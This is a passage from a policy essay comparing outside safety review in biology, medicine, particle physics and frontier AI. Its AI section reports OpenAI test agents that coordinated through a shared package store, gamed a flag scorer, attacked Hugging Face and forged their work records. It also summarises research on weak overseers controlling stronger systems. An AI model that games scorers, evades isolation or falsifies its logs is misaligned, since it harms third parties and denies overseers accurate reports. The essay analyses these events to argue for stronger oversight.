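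The local committees still exist. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, including natural germs and toxins. It would apply to every such experiment at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for it. According to an NIH comparison (2026), institutions would stop sending the agency yearly updates on their committees, but would have to post the members' names online and get NIH to approve a written assurance every four years. Comments were open until 19 October 2026, so the older guidelines remained in force that autumn.

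### Experiments on people

Doctors once made much the same claim as the physicists. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published 22 examples of research that had endangered patients, often without their knowledge. Even so, he thought a conscientious investigator was a more reliable safeguard than any rule.

In 1963 doctors injected cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the injections contained. From February 1966 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, required institutions that wanted its grants to have a committee review experiments on people beforehand.

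This rule didn't stop an experiment the service was running itself. Since 1932 its doctors had been observing about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, and they continued after penicillin became the standard cure. In 1969 the agency in charge asked a panel, made up mostly of doctors, whether to end the study. Only one member argued for treating the men, and the study kept going. Peter Buxtun, a former employee who had complained internally for years, then gave the story to a journalist, and the Associated Press published it in July 1972. Senators held hearings, a civil-rights lawyer sued on behalf of the men, and in July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions receiving money from the health department to have review boards.

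Like Brookhaven's panel, the 1969 Tuskegee panel was made up of experts in the subject, chosen by the people responsible for the work, and they saw no reason to stop. But the Tuskegee study had named victims, some of whom had died of syphilis, so no expert could tell the public that the danger was hypothetical. As with the tritium leak near Brookhaven, people with no training in the field could understand what had gone wrong.

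A review board today must have at least five members, including one whose main interests lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. Members can't vote on their own research, and university officials can't approve a study the board has rejected. This is better protection than the colliders had, although the university appoints the board and benefits from the grants that depend on the board's approval.

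Twenty years later an outside committee examined how well the system worked. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* named some of the people whom government doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, opened her department's files, and in January 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974.

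The committee also studied current research, reading the documents for 125 proposals and interviewing almost 1,900 patients. It found the protection adequate for most low-risk studies. For some riskier ones, the boards had approved consent forms that made the treatment sound more promising to seriously ill people than it was. Kent found a similar failing in the RHIC reports. In both cases the procedure was in order but the explanation was too reassuring. A review board evidently doesn't prevent this by itself, at least when most of its members come from the institution doing the research.

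The 1995 inquiry was more independent than the boards it examined, but it came decades too late for most of the subjects. It also dealt with the DOE's own past. The department's predecessor had kept experiments on identifiable patients, with medical files, secret, partly for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. By 1999 the DOE had been through a public reckoning over those experiments, yet Brookhaven still chose its own reviewers for RHIC.

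Review boards are now an ordinary part of medical research. NIH calls review boards, biosafety committees and animal-care committees the three "foundational pillars" of oversight. The rules are still changing. Rock-Torcivia reports in *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research* that a draft of 2 November 2026 would require a safety-monitoring plan for every clinical study NIH supports. Whether a study also needed independent monitors would depend on its risk.

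### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Defenders of this kind of work, called "gain of function" research, say it shows which natural mutations to watch for.

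The American government already had an advisory board for such questions, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes a board of up to 25 voting members, including microbiologists and law enforcement experts, that takes up issues when the government asks. After the experiments were over, the board advised the two teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, then changed its mind about the revised papers.

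Two accidents in the summer of 2014 had more effect. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research or made anyone ill, but both showed that leading American laboratories made basic mistakes. In July a group of scientists publicly called for limits on creating potential pandemic viruses. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

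Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a year's work on such a virus in one laboratory would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Fouchier answered that, with his laboratory's precautions, it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times higher than his. The more reassuring estimate came from the person doing the experiment, as it usually did with colliders. But in the virus debate other professionals published frightening estimates, and the accidents made it hard to believe that laboratory precautions worked as designed.

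The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a review panel of its own officials. Few projects reached it, because the researchers and the funder first had to decide that a project met a narrow definition. The department published little about how the panel worked. In January 2026, GAO's *High Risk Research*, a report by Congress's auditors, still recommended that the department share more about how it assesses and reduces risk.

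Covid led many people to want tighter rules, because they suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. Groups formed to press for such rules, including Biosafety Now, which has published weekly essays by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson since January 2024. In February 2025 a senator introduced a bill to ban federal research grants to institutions that do this kind of work. GAO notes that in March members of both houses proposed an independent board to approve or refuse funding for high-risk research. One version, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), passed committee that September. It would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, roughly what Posner had wanted for physics.

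The president acted first. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for gain-of-function work that might be dangerous and told officials to write a permanent policy. The result was the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. Federal money can no longer pay for work that is likely to make a biological agent more harmful, in any of seven listed ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. Work that only might do so goes through several stages:

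1. The researcher assesses the proposal and certifies the answer in writing.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five members and no conflicts of interest, helps to weigh the risks against the benefits and plan how to keep the work within the rules.
3. The funding agency checks the certificate and sends the case to an "independent third-party review body", which has about 90 days to make a recommendation.
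4. The agency decides whether to pay.

Kennedy's 1963 memorandum relied on agency heads to report their own experiments. The new policy reduces that weakness, because each year the review body may check up to a quarter of the certificates in which researchers say their work isn't dangerous. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false certificate.

In principle this comes closer to meeting the critics' four tests than anything at Brookhaven or CERN. The review happens before the experiment, its members must declare that they have no conflicts, researchers can't get the grant without it, and the recommendation goes to someone who can refuse the grant. But the agencies that fund the research created the "third party", its members include government officials, and the funding agency makes the final decision. The bills in Congress would have given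 that decision to a separate board.

Under these definitions, research counts as potentially dangerous only if experts think the bad outcome has a "non-trivial" chance of happening. Outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely" are excluded. Almost every physicist in 1999 would have put a strangelet disaster in that category, so a collider rule with the same wording would have exempted RHIC. It would also have left the decision to the people whose judgement Kent was questioning.

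The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal money. They must report similar work even when other sponsors pay for it, but a private company without federal grants is merely encouraged to follow the rules. According to a footnote, stopping the research everywhere would take a new law.

Scientists were divided over the new US rules. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the American Society for Microbiology as warning that the broad definitions would impede the response to future outbreaks. A news summary in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared that vague wording would cause confusion. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*,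 Wain-Hobson was pleased with the ban and noted that it puts most of the responsibility on the researcher.

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance, one in mid-November and one in January 2027, and it isn't clear how they fit together. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The funder's power to stop the work therefore took effect more than a year before the independent review did.

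### Mirror life

The closest biological counterpart to the strangelet is the mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth almost always uses the same one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Chemists can already make some of these reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

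In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds. They thought the technology was at least a decade away.

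The biology is uncertain. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers also saw a possible advantage for humans, because a mirror-image bacterium might be less able to infect normal cells. Like the strangelet argument, the case describes a plausible route to disaster, made of steps that nobody has tested together.

But the reaction was very different, and no alarmed outsider had to write to a magazine to prompt it. Germany's own check on the LHC had been a desk study by Lübbert. In 2025, by contrast, the country's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently and supported its key findings (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

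Other bodies have mostly made statements, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists several. Scientists at a 2025 meeting at Asilomar agreed that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

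The strongest measure against mirror organisms is a footnote in the July 2026 American policy, which counts creating them as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can't pay for it. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that much more has to happen before the first organism exists, including an understanding with China, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. According to the strategy, some scientists may try to create one anyway.

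Biologists had little to lose by agreeing to a ban on creating mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment says that the bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits, and BBC Science Focus knew of no group still working to create them, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects in the past, some as late as 2019. The scientists also deliberately excluded useful mirror molecules from the proposed ban. Nobody had built a laboratory for the organism, and few careers depended on it. RHIC's physicists faced the equivalent question after their machine was finished. Mirror life may show how insiders behave when they have little to lose from caution, and it is weak evidence that biologists are more public-spirited than physicists.

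### Comparing the cases

The table shows whether each of the five obstacles was present when people were deciding whether to impose review. "Partial" means that the obstacle existed but someone could get around it, or that the people involved were split.

| Case | Insiders reject outside judges | Nobody has the power to insist | Risk looks negligible | No organised pressure | Fear of precedent | Result |
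|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Compulsory for grant holders |
| Human subjects, 1966–74 | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Compulsory, later by statute |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2014–26 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Funding pause, panel, then partial ban |
| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | American funding ban, no review body |
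| RHIC, 1999 | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Laboratory's own panel |
| LHC, 2003–08 | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Partial | Laboratory's own groups, then a Council committee |

These marks are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them. For instance, biologists in 1974 asked for rules but wanted to write the rules themselves.

Two of the columns hardly vary. Some fear of setting a precedent was present in every case, so it can't explain why the colliders turned out differently. A lack of legal power explains the difference little better. In all four biological and medical cases, the government acted mainly by attaching conditions to its funding, and it could have done the same at RHIC. CERN's member states could also have done so together. A funder that can withhold money seems close to necessary for outside review, but clearly isn't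 sufficient. Such a funder also has no power over privately funded work, which includes most of what AI companies do.

The colliders had no one who could make the funder use its power. In recombinant DNA and mirror life, leading insiders asked for restraint. In human research, most of the profession would have been content to carry on, but the public could identify victims. Pathogen research had some of both pressures, with a divided profession and accidents that embarrassed the laboratories but hurt nobody. At RHIC and the LHC, insiders were nearly unanimous that there was no danger, and because a disaster would have killed everyone at once, there could be no victims for the public to identify.

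The columns for insiders and for perceived risk are also less separate than they look. Nobody in 1974 had calculated the danger from recombinant bacteria. It looked serious because respected biologists said they were worried, just as the danger from strangelets looked negligible because respected physicists said it was. When a danger has no track record, specialists largely determine how big it seems to everyone else. A low perceived risk may therefore partly result from the insiders' position, and treating it as a separate obstacle would count the same thing twice.

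This explanation fits all six cases, but so few cases are easy to fit. Five obstacles with three possible marks each allow 243 patterns, and the table has only six rows, two of them identical. Several other explanations would fit the evidence equally well. One is that biologists are exposed to the dangers of their own experiments. Another is that a biology project can stop for a year without ruining anyone, while a finished accelerator is very expensive to leave idle.

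The choice of cases is also a problem, because recombinant DNA and research on human subjects are famous precisely because review took hold there. A fair test would list every kind of research that worried somebody in, say, 1970, and count how many ended up with outside review. Warnings from insiders don't always lead to a review body. A number of astronomers have asked for international consultation before anyone sends powerful radio messages to other stars, but no body has the power to require it.

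The outside review that took hold in these fields was less independent than the critics of the colliders wanted. NIH housed the recombinant DNA committee and paid for the experiments, universities appoint their own human-subjects boards, and the funding agencies are responsible for creating the new pathogen review body. A committee from several agencies reviewed nuclear launches, but all the agencies belonged to the government that wanted the launches. Only the panel of Cambridge residents, set up because a mayor had a quarrel with Harvard, passed all four tests.

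## Which of these obstacles does AI oversight face?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are in much the same position as Brookhaven and CERN. Some of their own staff fear that future systems could escape human control or help someone make a weapon that kills on a vast scale. Each company assesses that danger in its own models, writes the report and decides whether to continue. The grant conditions that brought outside review to biology have little effect on these companies, because most of their funding is private.

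### Can outsiders judge an AI model?

Hardly anyone in the AI industry argues that outsiders lack the competence to review its work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). AI companies had already been bringing in outside researchers to test models and find loopholes that their own staff had missed.

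Access is the harder problem. Kent, working in Cambridge, could find the mistakes in the Brookhaven report because the report and the physics were public. Anyone who wants to know why an AI system misbehaved needs the company's private records, and the company chooses which ones to show.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision) could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files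 on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate any flag they needed. But in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify an agent that had got its flag improperly. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how it worked. Some agents also learned to falsify their records by making one command look like another. The investigators found such forgeries in about 7 per cent of the records they checked, all on a small scale.

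Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They planned to spend two days on site, with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 records. The extra records changed their account considerably. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent helping to run them.

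So outsiders could do the work, and they did it better when they saw more, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators had a fixed range of dates and seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts they described, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

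The three investigators couldn't read all the records, which often ran to millions of words each, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the searching. Those copies made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Other copies of the same model had been on the message board. Greenblatt later wrote, in a comment quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that the AI analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

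A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms, not the investigators. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and thought Congress might have to require it after serious incidents. Even that investigation would come after the event, whereas the critics of the colliders wanted a review before the experiments were run.

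### Who could insist on a review?

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

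The Commission picks the experts who test a model, and the company can't refuse them. Nobody had powers like these over CERN. But the Act doesn't make such tests routine, and it mostly exempts research and testing on a model that isn't yet on the market. OpenAI had never released the main model involved in the July attack, so a similar experiment could go wrong before the Commission had any reason to examine it.

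The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has no federal law that requires outside review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Donald Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

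On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists its main promises as strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and that the companies will meet to work out the standards themselves. The arrangement resembles CERN's in 2008, when outside scientists reported to the laboratory's governing council, except that the council represented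 governments, while a company's board answers to its shareholders.

Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't make them hire an outside auditor. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors but didn't require companies to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The company would normally hire its own auditor, as it does for financial accounts, and could release a new model between audits.

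| Scheme | Is outside review compulsory? | Who picks the reviewer? | Who can act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, whenever the Commission decides on it | The Commission | The Commission, by restricting the model or fining the company |
| White House accord | No | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| California SB 53 | No, only publication and incident reports | The company, if it wants one | The company; the state can penalise breaches of the law |
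| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Normally the company | Mainly the company |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Yes, before release | Nobody, because a government agency does the work | The government, which can hold up a release |

The last row is a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, examine a powerful model for 30 days before release, and the review could be extended by another 30. They could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has no shares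 in OpenAI, but it has its own interest in what these models can do because it breaks into foreign computers.

Another bill shows that a rule can easily fail to cover the event that inspired it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down an AI system after a dangerous incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

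Lack of authority is therefore a weaker excuse than it was for CERN, because Congress has jurisdiction over most of the companies and the EU can close its market to them. The obstacle in Washington is passing a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each house.

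### Does the risk look negligible?

CERN and Brookhaven answered questions about safety by reporting that the risk was negligible. A large share of AI researchers wouldn't say that about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey from October 2023, in which Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 18,459 people who had published at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 replies (15 per cent).

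One group of respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was about 16 per cent. Other respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A disaster can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause, so the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. For a third version of the question, about the next 100 years, the median was 5 per cent.

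These are rough opinions. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to, and all the replies came before the incidents of 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to any use of such numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can come from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement, and that forecasts of extinction by AI rest only on personal judgement.

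This is a good reason not to put 5 per cent into a cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible, since a company that calls the danger tiny is also relying on judgement. A 5 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, compared with at most 120 under the CERN trio's bound for RHIC. Disempowerment need not kill everyone, so 400 million is too high even if the 5 per cent is right. But if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the figure would still be 400,000.

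Low estimates can still be an obstacle, because a safety report usually covers one model, whereas the survey asked about all future AI. If companies released 100 powerful models, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 per cent. Yet every report could accurately describe a small risk, and a government that looked at one report at a time might never see a reason to intervene.

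### Who is pressing for it?

Almost every insider at RHIC thought a review unnecessary, but in AI some of the people with the most to lose from a slowdown have asked for a way to cause one. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the ability to control how fast the most advanced models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists signatories including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former head of mission alignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also endorsed the letter as a company.

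Anthropic was preparing a public offering when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and sceptics read the call as marketing. Paul Berg and his colleagues had no share sale planned when they made a similar call about recombinant DNA in 1974. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero mentions the sceptics' reading but takes Amodei at his word. A company can be sincere about a danger and also gain from looking careful, so outsiders would need a review to tell how careful it is.

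The most powerful opponent is Trump, who said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, also played down fears of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products. Romero quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China.

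Critics of AI now also have far more support among voters than the collider critics ever had. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites a November exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

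But the poll put AI and data centres in one question, and the ballot measures dealt with buildings. A data centre uses local land, water and electricity, so its neighbours have a reason to organise, as Brookhaven's neighbours did over the tritium in their groundwater. Politicians could satisfy many of them by making the companies pay for power lines, without anybody examining an AI model. Posner's method for valuing risk would put the benefit of removing a 5 per cent chance of death at $350,000 a person, compared with $7 for RHIC, though economists designed the method for much smaller risks. Olson's point that people rarely organise around widely shared interests would still apply.

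Congress may be slow to organise. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. California moved faster. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No one could have brought such a suit over strangelets, because no incident had occurred.

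### Are the companies afraid of setting a precedent?

This fear showed most clearly in May 2026, when the White House called off a signing ceremony for its order on AI security after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into something stricter. In June Trump signed an order that included the clause ruling out licensing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He seems to want to set a precedent, and he called on governments to require the same access at other companies. Altman replied within days that OpenAI would also adopt the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic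 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Bank supervisors work for the state, which sends them whether the bank likes it or not, but Anthropic chose its own evaluators. On 15 October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work and would publish its conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

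SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That investment gives Accenture a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

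OpenAI announced its own programme, with narrower terms, on 16 November. It includes METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which employees they talk to. Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

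Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought employees were valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards existed for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

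Both companies accepted the idea of outside review more readily than Brookhaven did, but then bargained over its terms. In October, according to NDTV, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Some of this concern is legitimate, since details of how to train a model are valuable to rivals and some could help an attacker. Unfortunately, reviewers often need these details to assess the danger.

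Reviewers who need to be invited back also have a reason to be gentle, even if they are unpaid. In a footnote to their report on the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues admitted that the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Only compulsory access would remove this incentive.

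One serious argument against making independent AI oversight compulsory now is that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a law specified today's tests, it might soon require tests that are no longer useful.

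Another objection is that regulation can protect large companies by burdening small ones. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, co-wrote a paper in September that warned of such "regulatory moats". Most of the proposals exempt companies with less than about $500 million in revenue, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost. Bogen also doubts that outside testers can change a company's behaviour without supporting measures (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

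Companies might also comply only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, who favours stronger rules, points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy of its own. He expects that a company acting in bad faith could produce a satisfactory risk report fairly easily.

As with colliders, these objections apply more to detailed testing rules than to a rule about who chooses the reviewers and what they may see. Amodei himself had called in June for compulsory tests and a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He based the proposal on aircraft certification. In November he added that companies should be liable for harm they cause carelessly, even if they have followed the rules.

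### Where the comparison with colliders fails

Max Tegmark, the cosmologist who helped correct the CERN trio's argument in 2005, now works on AI and has urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist who reportedly put a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark has put the constant above 90 per cent for a race to build such AI. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with Joshua Engels and two other colleagues, models control as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, with skill ratings like those in chess. In four test games, overseers facing a system 400 points stronger succeeded between about 9 and 52 per cent of the time.

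Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risk from RHIC was different, because no amount of care at Brookhaven could have changed whether strangelets are stable. A reviewer of RHIC could only have advised running it, delaying it or cancelling it, but a reviewer of an AI model can also recommend a repair, which makes review more useful in AI. However, a reassuring risk estimate is less likely to stay valid for AI, since a model that is safe under one set of precautions may be dangerous under another.

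AI has no natural equivalent of the cosmic-ray collisions that physicists compared with a collider's, and nobody can count how often other planets have built an AI and survived. Researchers have to rely on games like Tegmark's and on tests of existing models, which may not show how a stronger model would behave. But unlike physicists, who could not have safely made a small strangelet to see whether it grew, AI researchers can experiment on today's models, which Amodei calls a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong.

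The question also comes back with every new AI model. A new collider opened perhaps once a decade, so a standing review body would have been idle most of the time. AI reviewers would have steady work and could learn from one case to the next, but they would have little time for each. The bill in Congress would give the NSA 30 days to review a whole model, while METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months.

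Commercial competition makes delay more damaging for AI companies than it was for Brookhaven. Waiting a year for reviewers would have lost Brookhaven's physicists a year of data, but an AI company that waits may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is why Amodei wants rules that bind all of them. Governments likewise worry about falling behind China. Competition also leads AI companies to keep their work secret, which would hinder anyone who tried to do for AI what Kent did for RHIC.

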